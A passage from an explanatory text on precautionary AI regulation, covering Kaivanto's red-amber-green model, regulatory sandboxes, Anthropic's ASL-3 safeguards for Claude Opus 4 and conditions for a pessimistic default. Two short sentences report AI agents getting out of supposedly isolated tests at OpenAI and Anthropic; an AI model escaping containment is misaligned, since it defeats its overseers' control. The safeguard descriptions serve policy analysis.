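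Kaivanto builds a model around this middle option. A regulator compares the expected loss from wrongly blocking an innovation with the expected loss from wrongly allowing it. If the loss from wrongly blocking it would be much smaller, the regulator shows a red light, and if it would be much larger, a green one. In between, the regulator shows an amber light, which means waiting and monitoring. If the science can't distinguish safe systems from dangerous ones at all, the amber range disappears and the regulator chooses the mistake with the smaller expected loss. Kaivanto also warns that when people distrust the experts, each interest group will rely on its own estimate of the losses, so groups may disagree about which light is right.

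Kaivanto says regulatory sandboxes can keep a technology in the amber range. These are legal arrangements that let companies try something out on a small scale for a limited time while a regulator watches. They work only if the trial stays small, so they suit a medical chatbot in one hospital better than the most capable AI agents. OpenAI's agents, for example, got out of tests that were supposed to be isolated.

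The hardest case is a danger that has no adequate test. The default of assuming the worst then lasts until somebody invents one. Developers can fairly complain that this amounts to a ban, but people at risk can reply that the lack of a test is no reason to accept the danger. A time limit on the default doesn't resolve the conflict, because the danger may be just as great when the limit expires. A regular review at least requires the regulator to check whether better evidence or a cheaper precaution has become available.

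### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic applied a pessimistic default to one of its products. Its policy linked capability thresholds to numbered safety levels. Until then, all its models had run under the second level, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests and protecting their weights against opportunistic thieves. The third level, ASL-3, was meant to withstand sophisticated criminals and other attackers less capable than a national government.

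Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* states that the company had to move to the higher level of protection if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it still didn't know whether the model needed ASL-3 protection against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it switched the protection on.

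In Manson's terms, the damage was a mass-casualty attack, the knowledge condition was that nobody could rule out meaningful help from the model, and the remedy was a set of safeguards:

| Precaution | How it works | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Separate programs check what users type and what the model writes, and block a narrow range of weapons information | "Moderate" extra computing, and some harmless requests blocked |
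| Search for weaknesses | The company pays people who find ways past the classifiers and uses what they find to improve them | Not stated |
| Protection of the weights | More than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to authorise access | Not stated |

One of Anthropic's security controls limited how fast data could leave the systems that stored the model's weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them all. With a hypothetical 1,000 gigabytes of weights and a limit of one gigabyte an hour, the theft would take about six weeks, which would give staff a good chance to notice.

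Anthropic kept the safeguards narrow, aiming to stop people from extracting long chains of instructions. It accepted that a user might still get a single common fact, such as the chemical formula for the nerve agent sarin. Anthropic said it would keep testing the model and might remove or adjust the safeguards if it concluded that the model was below the threshold. It did not set a deadline or say what test result would be enough.

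The safeguards were probably worthwhile, because the mechanism was credible, the cost seems to have been modest, and the company could reverse the decision. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the safeguards cost $200 million a year and would stop half of the attacks that the model would otherwise make possible, and each attack would do $1 trillion of damage. Their expected benefit would exceed their cost if the yearly chance of such an attack without them were above 1 in 2,500. "We can't rule it out" doesn't by itself show that the probability was that high, and the benefit would be smaller if an attacker might have switched to a competitor's model.

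Starting early also let Anthropic work on the safeguards before they became essential. The company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that preparation began after its previous model, which had not needed the safeguards, because Anthropic expected that a later one might. A company that waits for proof of danger may have to build its safeguards while the danger is already present.

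Several other developers added safeguards in 2025 for the same reason. In 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, but it had also weakened its promise to pause, so a finding that safeguards were inadequate no longer automatically led to a stop.

Uncertainty had become an accepted reason for extra safeguards against misuse by customers. Precautions lagged behind for models that only staff and other AI agents used, as the break-ins during OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests showed. Companies too often treated isolation as adequate until it failed. Altman and Brockman's proposal to make developers prove their safeguards first would write assuming the worst into law, though its effect would depend on what counted as proof.

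### Conditions for a pessimistic default

The following conditions combine the expected-cost test with the most useful parts of the precautionary principles.

| Condition | What its supporters should show | What people dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | The possible harm is far greater than the cost of the precaution | Little when many people could die, but people disagree about how much future generations count |
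| Irreversibility | Nobody could undo the harm, or stop it after the first warning signs | Whether an AI catastrophe would happen too fast for people to correct |
| Credible mechanism | Experts can describe how the harm would happen, using steps they have independent reasons to believe | Much less for help with weapons than for AI that takes control |
| Quality of evidence | After a serious investigation, the probability could still be above C/L | How much evidence is enough, and who should have to produce it |
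| Cost of waiting | The expected harm prevented exceeds the lost benefits plus any new dangers | The size of AI's benefits, and whether less careful developers would take the lead |
| Evidence that would lift the default | There is a stated test, a required result and a date for review | Which test is good enough, and what to do if none exists |

Strength on one condition can partly make up for weakness on another. A more severe harm justifies a precaution at a lower probability, and a precaution with small downsides needs less evidence than one with large downsides. But severity can't make up for the lack of a credible mechanism, because then there is no reason to think the precaution would prevent more harm than it causes. Not knowing what evidence should end a precaution is less serious at first. A regulator can reasonably impose a short delay before anyone knows this, provided that somebody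 uses the time to find out.
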